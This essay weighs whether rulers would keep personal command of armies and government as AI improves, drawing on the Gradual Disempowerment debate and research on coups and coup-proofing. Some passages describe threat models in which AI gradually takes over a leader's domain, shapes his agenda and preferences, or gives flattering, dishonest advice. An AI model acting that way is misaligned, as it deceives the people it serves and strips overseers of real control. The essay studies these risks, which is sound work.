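# Would Ruling Elites Keep Personal Command of Armed Force and Government as AI Improves?

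## What is the claim that rulers would keep command, and what would count as losing it?

Gradual disempowerment is a proposed way in which people could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI systems replace them step by step, without any machine having to seize power. Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas, Nora Ammann, Deger Turan, David Krueger and David Duvenaud set out the idea in January 2025 in the paper *Gradual Disempowerment*. *Human Empowerment in an AI Society* summarizes it as people slowly handing over power until the large systems they depend on rely less on them and drift away from their interests.

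A common reply is that rulers would never let AI take command from them. On this view, presidents, party leaders and generals hold on to command of soldiers, police and policy because they fear rivals, coups and their own subordinates, and they would be just as suspicious of a machine subordinate. The reply concerns only the ruling elite, the small group of people who can give binding orders to a state's armed forces, police and senior officials. Whether everyone else keeps any influence is a separate question, and the two sides agree on much of it.

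### Why a state might stop needing its people

Kulveit and his co-authors argue that states serve their people partly because they need them. A state needs workers whose wages it can tax, recruits for the army and the police, and officials to collect the taxes and apply the law. This gives ordinary people power over the state that does not depend on anyone's goodwill, because workers can strike, soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and officials can delay carrying out orders. If AI can produce the taxable wealth, fight, and run government offices, states have less reason to serve their people.

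States would have motives to make the change anyway. A country that automates its industry and army may outcompete one that does not. An automated office costs less and works faster. And a government that wants firmer control may like staff who never strike, leak or refuse. Nobody involved has to want the end result. According to Robert Wilbin, who interviewed Duvenaud in August 2025, the paper claims that a loss of control could happen even if every AI does exactly what its users tell it.

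The argument so far is about citizens. In his reply, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson, a researcher at the institute Forethought, picks out passages where Kulveit and his co-authors extend it to rulers. They suggest that politicians may go on making decisions in name while they ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and even what the law is. Governments might come to see human decision-making as inefficient or a security risk. *The Veto Variable* (2026) restates the idea, describing how humans could keep nominal authority but lose effective influence through ordinary competition, without any single misaligned act.

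Humanity as a whole would find such a process hard to stop. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) attributes this to humanity having no defined seat of authority and no explicit objectives, so that control can be lost gradually through many local acts of delegation, each of them often rational. A state does have a seat of authority, and Davidson's objection starts from the point that someone there has the standing to notice the process and refuse.

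### Davidson's objection

Davidson accepts much of the argument about citizens. Once a state no longer needs their labour, it has less reason to look after them, and he expects power could pass to a fairly small number of capital owners, business executives and government officials. He cannot see how the people who lead the main states and AI companies would lose theirs as well, unless AI is misaligned. (Alignment is how far an AI system does what its developer or owner intends.)

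Davidson argues that only dozens of people control the two dominant countries, the United States and China, and the handful of leading AI companies. If developers have solved alignment, those people can have truthful and very capable AI assistants that will warn them if they are heading for catastrophe. They would also see their loss of power coming because it would be gradual, whereas a coup or a sudden AI takeover may become apparent only when it is too late to resist. They would have strong selfish reasons to prevent that loss. For them to lose power anyway, competitive pressure would have to outweigh their wish not to lose everything. Davidson doubts that it would, partly because he thinks so small a group could agree to hold back. He asks for a concrete account of how Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and the heads of the AI companies would lose power, and finds none in the paper.

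He allows that all humans could lose power even if alignment is solved, but he guesses this is ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. He describes the post as very rough notes from a couple of days' work, and the factor of ten is an informed guess that isn't based on a model.

The objection depends on the condition "unless AI is misaligned", and the two sides mean different things by it. Kulveit, replying to Davidson's post, distinguishes a modest standard, on which an AI does what its developer wants and approves of and resolves conflicts among those wants reasonably well, from an ambitious one, on which it does what humanity would want on full reflection. He thinks gradual disempowerment can happen under the modest standard. Davidson replies that if AI met even that standard, he would worry much less about gradual disempowerment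 than about AI that seeks power. Another of the paper's co-authors adds that an aligned system may perform worse than a less safe one, and competition could then lead people, including rulers, not to use it even if they know how to get it.

The step about truthful advice looks weak too, and Davidson gives the best case against it. Companies might stop offering AI that answers honestly on topics that embarrass them. States might prefer AI that flatters their motives and justifies what they already do. A company could even deceive itself so thoroughly that its own owners have no honest AI to consult. Davidson found this more convincing than he had expected, but he kept his view because AI has to be truthful wherever people can check it, and that truthfulness may well spread to topics they can't check. Someone else in the discussion asked why political leaders today so regularly appoint and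 listen to bad advisers. That is a fair question, because truthful advice protects only rulers who want to hear it, and rulers have often avoided it.

It is also not settled that the people concerned are few. Kulveit denies that dozens of people control a large state or company, and thinks the person nominally in charge is often closer to its servant. When Davidson makes the strongest opposing case he can, he counts hundreds of senior company staff, officials and owners among those who would have to act.

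Davidson expects rulers to keep the power to get what they want, even though he expects humans to make almost none of the decisions. He thinks this could be good if the AI is aligned, and compares insisting on human judgement to letting a ten-year-old make the big decisions. The popular reply that leaders will cling to command because they fear betrayal is a stronger claim, and it relies on a motive that Davidson barely uses.

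### The claim in a form that evidence can test

Joined together, the popular reply and Davidson's objection come to four premises.

1. Rulers fear their agents.
2. That fear outweighs what they would gain by delegating.
3. Formal command remains real command.
4. The few at the top can resist competition.

An agent here is whoever carries out a task for someone else, called the principal, and the two may want different things. A general is the president's agent and the colonels' principal. Historians and political scientists can test the premise about fear against a long record of how rulers have treated their officers. The premise supports the claim less than it first appears to, because a ruler who fears his generals has a reason to keep command away from them, and that may also be a reason to give their work to an AI that obeys only him.

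The second premise concerns how much rulers would give up to keep command. Anyone who keeps a decision for himself loses whatever a faster, cheaper or more competent agent would have achieved. Experimenters can measure that loss for ordinary people choosing over sums of money. For rulers, the evidence has to come from cases in which keeping command meant losing something they valued, such as the efficiency of an army, because cases in which they lost nothing show very little about what they would give up.

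The third premise depends on the distinction economists draw between formal and real authority in organisations. Formal authority is the recognised right to decide. Real authority is actual influence over what is decided, whoever holds the right. If a minister signs every file his officials prepare without reading it, he has formal authority over the files but the officials have the real authority. Davidson seems to assume that people with formal power over the state will keep their power. Kulveit asks why anyone should expect formal authority to keep bringing real authority, and points to how much of British government is carried out in the king's name.

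The paper's side argues that competition could lead rulers to give up command even if no one tricks them. One of Kulveit's co-authors imagines a leader who knowingly accepts a bargain in which he will be rich and powerful for the next hundred years, and then his AI will take over his domain and do as it pleases. The more leaders accept such a bargain, the harder it becomes to refuse, because those who refuse lose the short-run strength they need to survive. Davidson answered that the story still assumes misalignment, since the leader could have handed his domain to an AI that represents his interests. The co-author denied this, replying that sometimes the available trade-offs are bad and people who care mostly about the near future will accept them. They therefore disagree partly about AI and partly about how far ahead rulers look.

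The claim needs all four premises, plus enough alignment for them to matter. How rulers would lose command depends on which premise fails. If they do not mind delegating, they may give command away knowingly. If they can hold formal authority without real authority, they may lose command without noticing. If competition is too strong, they will notice the loss but be unable to do much about it.

### Which decisions someone might hand over

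"Command" covers at least three kinds of decision: single attacks, administration, and strategy or policy. A ruler's personal stake differs greatly among them.

Military debate distinguishes three levels of human control over a single attack. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each attack. With a human on the loop, the machine proceeds on its own, and a person can only watch and stop it. With a human out of the loop, no person has any part in the attack. An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. According to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026), the operator of such a weapon may not know exactly what it will strike, or where, or when. A remotely flown drone, by contrast, may leave the whole choice of target to its operator. The article also notes that not every autonomous weapon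 uses AI.

Officials and experts do not use these words consistently. Tan (2026) complains in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. According to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story carried by NDTV, the American doctrine on choosing targets, revised in April 2026, describes current systems as "human in the loop" because a human initiates the action. The doctrine also anticipates systems in which AI initiates and humans monitor, which most people would call "on the loop", and says that the speed of war may require fully autonomous ones. Asked about the story, a Pentagon official said that a human is always in the loop "for critical operational decisions", but "critical" could cover many decisions or very few.

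Control over individual attacks is a poor test of whether rulers keep command, because heads of state rarely approve them. A pilot or battery commander usually decides, under rules set by their superiors. If an army gives that decision to a machine, the ruler may lose no control as long as he still sets the rules and can order a halt that takes effect. He could even gain control, since a machine will not refuse on grounds of conscience. The spread of autonomous targeting therefore does not by itself refute the claim that rulers keep command, though it would begin to if the fighting ran too fast for any order from the top to matter.

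Administration is the daily work of the state, such as assessing taxes, paying benefits, granting permits, directing police patrols and drafting regulations. Rulers handed this work to other people long ago and cannot watch most of it. AI changes which agent does the work, and perhaps how well the ruler can monitor that agent. At this level, Kulveit and his co-authors expect AI to do much of the implementation of the law while humans nominally remain sovereign.

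Strategy and policy are the decisions that rulers do make themselves, or at least believe they make, such as whether to go to war, whom to promote, what to spend and which laws to propose. These decisions matter most to the question of whether rulers would surrender command. Handing them over is also the hardest to observe, because a leader can do it without any order or announcement, by asking for advice and taking it.

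### Three ways it could turn out

To tell these cases apart, we need a way to say who decides when a ruler takes advice. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) borrows three answers from the study of power. For Robert Dahl, one person has power over another to the extent that he can make the other act in ways he otherwise would not. Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz added control of the agenda, which means keeping options from being considered at all. Steven Lukes added shaping what people want, which is the hardest kind to detect because the person affected has no complaint. The paper formally models the first as the extent to which the human complies with advice and the second as a reduction in what the human can guarantee, but it leaves out the third.

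All three apply to a head of government with an AI adviser. The adviser may change his mind, offer him three options and leave out a fourth, or, over some years, alter what he thinks his country needs.

In the first outcome, rulers keep real authority. They can delegate almost everything and still have it, as long as an order to change course would work and they could still form views of their own that would lead them to give one. Davidson's contented leader, whose superhuman assistants do all the work, has real authority if both conditions hold. Approving every strike and decree by hand is not enough, because a leader who does so may still not meet them.

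In the second outcome, rulers keep only the title. They sign documents, appear on television and receive ambassadors, but AI systems decide the content of policy, and the rulers cannot check those systems or, in practice, overrule them. This need not feel like defeat, or even go badly for them. *The Veto Variable* recalls Tocqueville's picture of a mild and provident power that keeps the people in its care in perpetual childhood. Tocqueville was describing citizens, but a president whom AI serves well could be in the same position. Davidson might not consider that much of a loss if the AI really did pursue the president's interests. But it is clearly a loss of command, and the claim that rulers would never allow such a loss covers this benevolent version too.

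In the third outcome, one ruler gains authority at the expense of ministers, legislators, officers and voters, who lose influence because he no longer needs them. In a December 2025 interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, Rose Hadshar, also of Forethought, described the broader form of this, in which a small elite gains de facto control over global political and economic decisions, possibly by gradual steps with no open grab for power. *Extreme Power Concentration*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that solving alignment would not prevent this, because AI that reliably obeys its operators strengthens them, whoever they are. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours, in *Extreme power concentration*, describes the result as the political disempowerment of almost all humans.

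Whether this third case refutes or supports Kulveit depends on whose power we count. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales distinguishes domination, where someone holds illegitimate power over others, from incapacitation, where people lose the means to build decent lives, and disenfranchisement, where humanity no longer influences the decisions that shape civilisation. A dictator's whims would still count as human influence, so his rule would not disenfranchise humanity in this sense, however thoroughly he dominated his subjects. Evidence that rulers use AI to strengthen their control therefore supports the claim that they would keep command, but it is no reason for anyone else to feel reassured.

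The second and third outcomes can also occur one after the other in the same country. A ruler who replaces the officers and officials who might defy him gains authority over everyone they used to protect, but he also dismisses the people best placed to tell him if the new system stops obeying him.

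## Why do rulers guard command over soldiers and police?

A ruler cannot fight off an invasion or a rebellion alone, so he has to arm other people, who may have ambitions of their own. Machiavelli warned princes against hiring mercenary captains, because an able captain would use his strength for himself and a poor one would lose the war. A force strong enough to protect a ruler is also strong enough to overthrow him, a problem political scientists call the guardianship dilemma.

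The dilemma arises because the qualities that let an army defend a ruler also let it overthrow him. To defeat rebels, he needs well-armed, well-led units that move quickly on one commander's order, but such units can also surround the palace before anyone organises a defence. If he keeps them small, short of ammunition or divided, they threaten him less, but rebels and foreign armies threaten him more. *The Guardianship Dilemma* (McMahon and Slantchev, 2015) describes a choice between building the force and risking that it turns on him, and doing without it and staying exposed to other threats. Costa Rica has no army, but most rulers have too many enemies to do the same.

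### How autocrats lose power

The political scientist Milan Svolik counted how dictators left office between 1946 and 2008. About two thirds left by unconstitutional means. Insiders from the government or the armed forces removed 205 of those 303 leaders, more than two thirds, while popular uprisings removed about a tenth.

Geddes, Wright and Frantz count regime collapses instead. Their *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions* covers 280 autocratic regimes between 1946 and 2010, and defines a regime as the rules, often unwritten, that determine which group leaders come from and who influences policy. Their data are usually cited as showing that coups account for 35% of authoritarian regime collapses since 1945, about half Svolik's figure.

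Both shares can be right. If officers replace a general with another man from the same inner circle, Svolik records a fallen leader, while Geddes and her co-authors record a change of leadership in a regime that carries on. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz's *The Rising Threat of Revolt in Autocracies* gives the example of Argentina's military dictatorship of 1966 to 1973, in which coups toppled two of the three leaders. The shares also have different denominators. Svolik's covers only unconstitutional exits, so it leaves out dictators who died in office or stepped down under a term limit. Insiders removed somewhat under half of all the dictators he counted. The regime share includes governments that lost an election or changed their own rules.

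Svolik's count is the better guide to what a ruler fears. Geddes and colleagues find that only about 45% of leadership changes in autocracies ended the regime, but a dictator whose deputy arrests him loses power even if the regime survives.

Neither share is very precise, because researchers disagree about how many coups there have been. *Leadership Transitions and Survival*, a dissertation on coups, reports that Archigos, a database of the world's leaders, has about 145 irregular exits from office between 1945 and 2015, more than half of them coups. It also reports 245 removals by coup between 1950 and 2024 in Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne's list, and the extra nine years do not explain so large a gap. McMahon and Slantchev, who also cite Archigos, give 260 coups between 1919 and 2004, or nearly 9% of all leadership changes, including those in democracies.

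The ways autocrats lose power have changed too. Using Svolik's data, which they updated to 2012, Kendall-Taylor and Frantz found that military coups removed almost half of the autocrats who lost office in the 1960s and 1970s, but less than 10% in the last decade they covered. The share who fell amid a revolt tripled after the Cold War, from 4% to 12%. They attribute the decline in coups partly to the disappearance of military regimes, which usually change leaders by coup, and partly to Western governments that suspended aid after coups. Since 2020, a period their data don't cover, officers have taken power in Mali, Guinea, Burkina Faso, Niger and Gabon. A ruler today still has reason to fear his own officers, and more reason than his predecessors to fear a revolt.

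### What happens to them afterwards

Many autocrats cannot expect a comfortable retirement, so they can take fewer risks with their hold on power than a politician who expects one. Geddes and colleagues found that in personalist dictatorships, where one man has wide discretion over policy and appointments, 69% of rulers went into exile or prison, or died violently, immediately after losing power. The figure was 37% in regimes run by a dominant party, with monarchs and military rulers in between.

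A fallen ruler's fate depends as much on what replaces him as on the kind of regime he ran. His former allies decide what happens to him if his own circle takes over, but his enemies decide if the regime falls too, and in that case a higher proportion of rulers were punished for every type of autocracy except military regimes. Fallen autocrats fare better under democracy than under another dictatorship. After dominant-party rule, the chance of escaping all three fates was 36% if a new autocracy took over and 80% if the country democratised. For personalist rulers, the chance rose only from 16% to 36%. Geddes and her co-authors suggest that personalist rulers leave behind no strong party or professional army that could enforce a promise of immunity, which would also explain why they seldom negotiate their way out.

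Leaders of military regimes also faced a high annual risk of removal, 16% to 20% depending on the data, compared with about 5% for monarchs. The premise that rulers fear their agents is therefore well supported, at least for autocrats. The fear is greatest where one man has taken the most personal command, although he may have taken it because he was afraid.

### An example with invented numbers

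Suppose a ruler can keep either a weak guard or a strong one. He could be overthrown from outside his government, by rebels or a foreign army, or by the guard in a coup. He survives only if he escapes both, so if the two risks are independent, his chance of survival is the chance of escaping one multiplied by the chance of escaping the other. All figures in the table are invented.

| Outside threat | Guard | Risk of overthrow from outside | Risk of a coup | Chance of survival |
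|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Weak | 30% | 5% | 66.5% |
| High | Strong | 10% | 20% | 72.0% |
| Low | Weak | 10% | 5% | 85.5% |
| Low | Strong | 3% | 20% | 77.6% |

With a weak guard under a high threat, for instance, survival is 0.70 × 0.95, or 66.5%. The ruler should strengthen the guard only when the outside threat is high. When that threat is low, a stronger guard would add 15 points of coup risk and remove only seven points of outside risk.

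Even under the high threat, the ruler would do better with the weak guard if the strong guard's coup risk were a little over 26% instead of 20%. No ruler can estimate these risks to within a few percentage points, so a ruler may reasonably keep his army weaker than his generals say it needs to be.

### When an outside threat keeps the army loyal

In the table, a strong guard poses the same coup risk whatever outside threats the ruler faces. McMahon and Slantchev argue that the traditional account makes this mistake. Officers who seize power inherit the ruler's enemies, so they have to defeat those enemies as well as the ruler.

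In their model a ruler picks a general and decides how many resources to give him. The general then chooses between loyalty and a coup, and afterwards whoever is in charge faces the outside threat. Call the general's strength S, meaning his competence multiplied by his resources, and call the size of the threat T. The ruler's own defences have a strength of 1. Each side's chance of winning a fight is its share of the total strength, so a coup succeeds with probability S/(S + 1), and the general defeats the outside threat with probability S/(S + T). Ruling the country is worth 1 to him, his present position is worth b, and attempting a coup costs him c whether or not it works. The two choices are then worth:

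- Loyalty: b × S/(S + T)
- A coup: S/(S + 1) × S/(S + T) − c

In another invented example, b is 0.5, c is 0.1 and S is 4. If the threat is 2, loyalty is worth about 0.33 and a coup about 0.43, so the general rebels. If the threat is 12, loyalty is worth 0.125 and a coup 0.10, so he stays loyal. The switch from rebellion to loyalty comes at a threat of 8. A growing threat reduces the value of loyalty and the value of the prize in the same proportion, but the cost of the attempt stays fixed, so a coup eventually becomes worth less than loyalty. If a coup cost nothing, the size of the threat would not affect his loyalty.

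McMahon and Slantchev find that no coup happens when everyone knows the size of the threat. The ruler picks the most competent general from the groups that gain most from the existing order. If even that general would rebel with a full-strength army, the ruler gives him only as large a force as will keep him loyal. The ruler always puts his own survival first, even if this leaves the country badly defended.

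Coups become possible again when the general knows more about the threat than the ruler does, which is likely because assessing threats is the army's job. Suppose only the general knows whether the threat is large or small. If the ruler is fairly sure it is small, he gives the army only enough resources to meet a small threat. The general stays loyal, but the army is unprepared if the threat is large. If the ruler thinks a large threat is likely, he gives the army more, though still less than it would need to meet one. If the threat then turns out to be small, the general uses the extra strength against him. On this account, rulers fall more because they are uncertain about foreign and domestic enemies than because those enemies are strong, and a ruler with good intelligence of his own has less to fear from a strong army.

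McMahon and Slantchev also dispute a common view of the loyalty-competence trade-off, the choice between able subordinates who could betray a ruler and weaker ones who depend on him. Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin had argued that rulers may prefer less able agents, because a clever one can tell when the enemy is weak enough for betrayal to be safe. McMahon and Slantchev reply that a ruler pays for an army's resources but not for its general's competence, so he should hire the best general and give him a smaller army. This works only if a small army under a brilliant commander is no more dangerous than a larger one under a dull commander. That holds in their model, which multiplies competence by resources, but a real ruler might doubt it, since a brilliant officer can also win over other people's troops.

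McMahon and Slantchev say they are not offering a general model of coups. They leave out how plotters recruit each other and keep the plot secret, and they assume that every resource is as useful in a coup as in a war, although submarines, for example, are of little use in a coup. Their main idea has some support from two studies they cite, one of wars and one of international crises, which found coups less likely at such times, though those studies explain the pattern differently. In the table, if the high threat cut the strong guard's coup risk from 20% to 5%, the ruler's chance of survival would rise to 85.5%, and his decision would be easy.

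### When the army stands aside

Soldiers can also betray a ruler by doing nothing. In Jack Paine's model in *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma* (2022), a ruler chooses between a more competent army and one that is less able but more dependent on him personally. The army can defend him, overthrow him, or stand aside and let outsiders take over. Officers deciding whether to stand aside consider how they would fare under the new government. A competent professional army has good prospects, because almost any government will need one. An army of the ruler's relatives and clients would probably not survive him, so it has more reason to defend him.

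This weakens the idea that a strong outside threat should lead a ruler to choose a competent army. The more likely the outsiders are to win, the more he has to fear from an army that could accept their victory, so he may choose a loyal army over a competent one even when he is in great danger. Paine's main exception is a threat from radicals who would destroy the officers along with the ruler. A competent army has strong reason to fight them, so the ruler can safely have one.

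In the invented example, the chance that the strong guard would stand aside adds to the risk of overthrow from outside. If it raised that risk from 10% to more than about 17%, the ruler would be better off with the weak guard even under the high threat. Paine therefore disagrees with McMahon and Slantchev about how danger affects loyalty, but much of the disagreement is about who the enemy is. An officer can often expect to keep his post if a crowd demanding elections wins, but seldom if a foreign conqueror does.

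Rulers can also keep an army's loyalty by sharing command. Meng and Paine, in *Power Sharing and Authoritarian Stability*, argue that regimes founded by rebels last unusually long because their leaders learned to share power. A rebel leader in a long war has to delegate control to his top commanders to win. After victory, their shared history makes each side's promises believable, so he can leave them in control of troops with less risk. These rulers were safer for delegating real command, but they delegated it to people they had fought alongside for years.

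### Police who refuse to shoot

Most dictatorships leave daily repression to the police and the secret police. These forces can arrest and intimidate people, but they usually cannot put down a mass revolt. The ruler generally needs the army for that, just when its officers are judging whether he can stay in power.

It can be easy for soldiers and police to refuse orders. In August 1991, senior Soviet officials, including the head of the KGB, the secret police, tried to take power from Mikhail Gorbachev. The KGB's elite Alpha unit did not storm the Russian parliament building, where the resistance had gathered, and the coup collapsed within days. In Tunisia and Egypt in 2011, according to scholars whom Kendall-Taylor and Frantz cite, relatively professional armies resisted calls for a brutal crackdown, whereas Syria's largely clan-based and highly loyal security services rushed to defend the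 regime. This contrast fits Paine's argument. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz add that peaceful movements win over more soldiers and police than violent ones, which gives protesters a reason to stay peaceful and a frightened ruler a reason to provoke them.

A ruler who sets up a secret police service to watch his generals also needs someone to watch the service, because its chief knows what others are planning and has regular access to the ruler. In October 1979 the head of South Korea's intelligence agency shot President Park Chung-hee dead over dinner.

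### The tools of coup-proofing

Measures that make a coup harder go by the name of coup-proofing. James Quinlivan's *Coup-Proofing* (1999), a study of Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Syria, remains the usual starting point. He identified these tools:

- **Trusted people in the key posts.** The ruler fills the positions from which someone could launch a coup with relatives or members of a community that would suffer if he fell. Saddam Hussein drew heavily on Iraq's Sunni Arab minority for his security apparatus.
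- **A second army.** A parallel force, with its own chain of command to the ruler, stands between the regular army and the palace. The Saudi National Guard, which recruits from tribes with old ties to the royal family, has long done this work.
- **Several security agencies that watch each other.** Under Hafez al-Assad, Syria had separate intelligence services for the army, the air force and civilian life, with overlapping duties. An officer who plotted had to escape the notice of all of them, and none of them could safely plot with him.
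- **Professional skill in the regular forces.** Quinlivan thought that a ruler protected by the other tools could let his regular soldiers become expert in their trade. Saudi Arabia bought advanced American fighter aircraft and paid for the training to fly them.
- **Money.** All of this is expensive, and people have to be better off with the ruler than without him. In March 2011, as revolts spread through the Arab world, the Saudi king announced 60,000 new jobs in the Interior Ministry, which runs the police.

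Other rulers move officers around so that none of them builds a personal following. In December 1973 Mao Zedong made the commanders of eight of China's military regions exchange posts. Xi Jinping has gone further by purging generals.

Governments sometimes arm civilians for the same purpose. Carey, Colaresi and Mitchell (2016), in *Risk Mitigation, Regime Security, and Militias*, studied why governments in countries such as Thailand, India and Libya support irregular armed groups that have a recognised link to the state but stand outside its regular forces. They find that one incentive is to offset the risk of a coup. Supporting such groups makes sense if a ruler wants to keep anyone else from holding too many weapons, even if he doesn't hold them all himself.

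Coup-proofing can backfire because officers notice it. Uganda's president, Milton Obote, came to fear General Idi Amin and demoted him. In January 1971, while Obote was abroad, Amin overthrew him before he could finish sidelining the general. Coup-proofing also tends to make an army fight worse, and the next section discusses how much of that rulers will accept.

Rulers who use these tools leave some military decisions to others, but they keep control of who holds which post, which units may move near the capital, and who reports to whom. Such an autocrat will personally approve even the appointment of a brigade commander. If he guards command over AI systems for the same reasons, he will probably care most about who can change their instructions and whom they obey.

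### How elected leaders secure obedience

Elected leaders face the same dilemma in principle, but in established democracies they rely less on personal loyalty, partly because the law limits which orders soldiers may obey. German soldiers must refuse orders that would involve a crime, so they obey an office acting within legal limits, whoever holds it. Legislatures can also limit the keeping and funding of armies. In England, the Bill of Rights of 1689 forbade the Crown to keep a standing army in peacetime without Parliament's consent, and the United States Constitution bars Congress from funding the army for more than two years at a time.

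Democracies also divide command, sometimes in ways similar to those autocrats use. An American president is commander-in-chief, but Congress declares war and writes the rules for the forces, the Senate confirms senior officers, and state governors normally command their own National Guard. In 1955 India abolished the post of commander-in-chief of its army and put the three services on an equal footing, so that no single officer commanded them all. A general who wanted to seize power would have to win over people who answer to different superiors, and so would a president who wanted to use the army against his voters. While autocrats use coup-proofing to protect themselves, divided command in a democracy also protects the public from the leader.

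Leaders of settled democracies rarely worry that their officers will arrest them. Peter Feaver's *Armed Servants* (2003) describes a milder problem, in which officers obey in form but drag their feet, leak to the press, or inflate the cost of options they dislike. President Truman had this kind of trouble with General Douglas MacArthur, who publicly challenged his policy on the Korean War. Truman dismissed him in April 1951, and MacArthur came home to parades, but there was no suggestion that the army would attempt a coup. Such leaders have an interest in agents who carry out instructions promptly, but they do not face exile if their officers resist.

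Daron Acemoglu, Davide Ticchi and Andrea Vindigni argued in 2008 that a country's first democratic government is vulnerable to a coup because it no longer needs a well-paid army for repression and cannot convincingly promise not to cut it. McMahon and Slantchev question this, since nobody can disband an army overnight and the threat of a coup should itself persuade the government to keep paying. Either way, elections alone do not protect a leader from his soldiers. Egypt's army removed Mohamed Morsi in 2013, about a year after he won the presidency. An elected leader in his position fears a coup as an autocrat does, but has fewer ways to prevent one because the law limits whom he can appoint and dismiss.

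## How much will rulers give up to keep decisions in their own hands?

An army that cannot overthrow its ruler often fights poorly, so the amount of fighting power a ruler will give up to prevent a coup shows how much he wants to keep command.

### What coup-proofing costs an army

Caitlin Talmadge's *Different Threats, Different Militaries* (2016) compares armies by how they promote officers, train soldiers, arrange command and share information. An army built to win wars promotes officers who perform well, trains realistically, lets field commanders make decisions, and passes information quickly between units. A ruler who fears a coup tends to promote loyal officers, limit exercises, make officers ask headquarters before they act, and discourage them from talking to each other. Such a ruler sometimes punishes able officers too. These practices make both coups and offensives harder to carry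 out. Contrary to Quinlivan, Talmadge finds that rulers who fear coups often keep their regular soldiers from becoming expert, and she argues that even a severe foreign threat overrides this fear only slowly and partially, if at all.

Talmadge, in *The Dictator's Army* (2015), tests the argument on two pairs of enemies, North and South Vietnam, and Iran and Iraq. Her earlier thesis, *Explaining Military Effectiveness* (2011), says she chose them because she wanted evenly matched opponents, similar in wealth, population, type of regime and how much they stood to lose. Political leaders in all four countries interfered heavily in their armies, but in different ways. For each of the main ground battles in which outside powers played little part, she judged whether units held together, handled basic tactics, and could combine infantry, armour, artillery and aircraft. She did not rank armies by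 casualties, because an army may lose few men either through skill or by running away.

North Vietnam's army fought much better than South Vietnam's, although the two countries had equal populations and almost the same level of economic development, and the South received huge amounts of American aid. Southern leaders exempted one unit, the 1st Division, from their usual coup-proofing, and it fought about as well as the North Vietnamese. In the Iran-Iraq War, Iran's new leaders sidelined the units that had trained with the Americans under the Shah, although those units did better at first than the revolutionary volunteers. From about 1982 to 1986, neither Iran nor Iraq could break the stalemate.

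North Vietnamese leaders interfered in their army as much as the others did, but they did so to reward competence and encourage hard training. So close political control does not always make an army worse. The damage comes from measures that protect a ruler against his own officers, and a ruler who trusts them can keep control with much less harm to the army.

Two pairs of countries are too few to show how much coup-proofing weakens armies in general. Talmadge assessed both the leaders' policies and the armies' performance, so her view of one may have influenced her view of the other. The sides were also unevenly matched, since Iran had three times Iraq's population and Iraq had far more and better weapons. Comparing units within one army avoids such differences between countries, but leaders may also have sent their best men to the units they favoured.

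Pilster and Böhmelt (2011), in *Coup-Proofing and Military Effectiveness in Interstate Wars, 1967–99*, use statistics instead. They argue that coup-proofing makes soldiers worse leaders, reduces their initiative and hampers coordination between units. They therefore expect a country to fight worse the more it coup-proofs relative to its opponent, and test this against data on battlefield outcomes. Powell (2014), in *Regime Vulnerability and the Diversionary Threat of Force*, cites their work as evidence of the damage and explains that rival forces take resources away from the regular army and make it harder for the parts of the military to work together. Both papers agree with Talmadge's cases, but wars between states were rare in those decades, and governments that fear coups are often poor and badly run, which would weaken their armies even without coup-proofing.

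Rulers can also recover some of the security they lose. According to *Recouping after Coup-Proofing*, when a foreign threat appears, leaders who have weakened their armies to prevent coups compensate by seeking chemical, biological or nuclear weapons and by forming alliances. A ruler who does this has given up less security than his army's condition suggests, and he has shown that he will look hard for protection that can't be turned against him.

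### Why a threatened ruler prefers a duller deputy

The loyalty-competence trade-off applies to ministers and advisers as well as generals. *Dictators and Their Viziers* (Egorov and Sonin, 2011) models a ruler who appoints a vizier, or chief deputy, knowing that a plotter may try to recruit him. McMahon and Slantchev dispute Egorov and Sonin's view of the trade-off.

Suppose, in an invented example, that 40% of plotters are strong enough to win if the vizier joins them, and every other plot fails whatever he does. Staying loyal is worth 30 to him, joining a winning plot is worth 100, and joining a losing one is worth −100 because the ruler will execute him. A dull vizier can't tell strong plotters from weak ones, so joining is worth 0.4 × 100 − 0.6 × 100, or −20, on average, and so he always stays loyal. A clever vizier can tell, so he joins every strong plotter, and the ruler falls in 40%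 of plots.

The clever vizier is also better at running the country. Suppose his work is worth an extra 10 to the ruler each year, keeping the throne is worth 100, and having him in office raises the chance that a plot succeeds by 40 percentage points. If the chance of a plot in a given year is 5%, the expected loss from appointing him is 0.05 × 0.4 × 100, or 2, which is much less than the 10 he adds. If the chance is 50%, the expected loss is 20, and the ruler should appoint the dull vizier. The choice changes at 25%. Insecure rulers therefore give up the most competence, and a secure one may give up none.

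Other models explain the same preference differently. In Zakharov (2016), *The Loyalty-Competence Trade-Off in Dictatorships and Outside Options for Subordinates*, able subordinates have better prospects under another ruler than less able ones do. They therefore have less reason to stake everything on the present ruler's survival, much like Paine's professional officers. Gehlbach, in *Dictators and Their Viziers, Absent and Present*, previews a model in which the deputy may seize power himself and the ruler can choose to have no deputy. An incompetent ruler may do without one, as Idi Amin did when he served as his own defence minister. Most rulers choose a deputy of middling ability, and Gehlbach's example is Stalin's choice of Molotov. An unusually able ruler can risk an able deputy, as Atatürk could with İsmet İnönü.

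These examples illustrate the models but do not test them. *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (The Moscow Times, 2013), by one of the vizier paper's two authors, concedes that the paper's model is a "toy model", useful for a rough idea but often impractical for precise estimates. The model also depends on the vizier wanting something for himself. If a ruler believed that an AI adviser wanted nothing, he would have no reason under the model to prefer a stupid one.

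### Saddam Hussein loosens his grip

Saddam Hussein helped stage two coups in July 1968, the second against the officers who had joined him in the first. He later compared the army to a pet tiger, according to one of his generals. After he invaded Iran in September 1980, his fear of the army showed in how he ran the war. As Talmadge describes it, soldiers could not retreat unless the enemy outnumbered them by a set ratio, and commanders referred almost every decision to Baghdad. Intelligence officers listened in on corps headquarters. Commanders hid their losses because admitting them could mean execution, so they did not get the reinforcements they needed.

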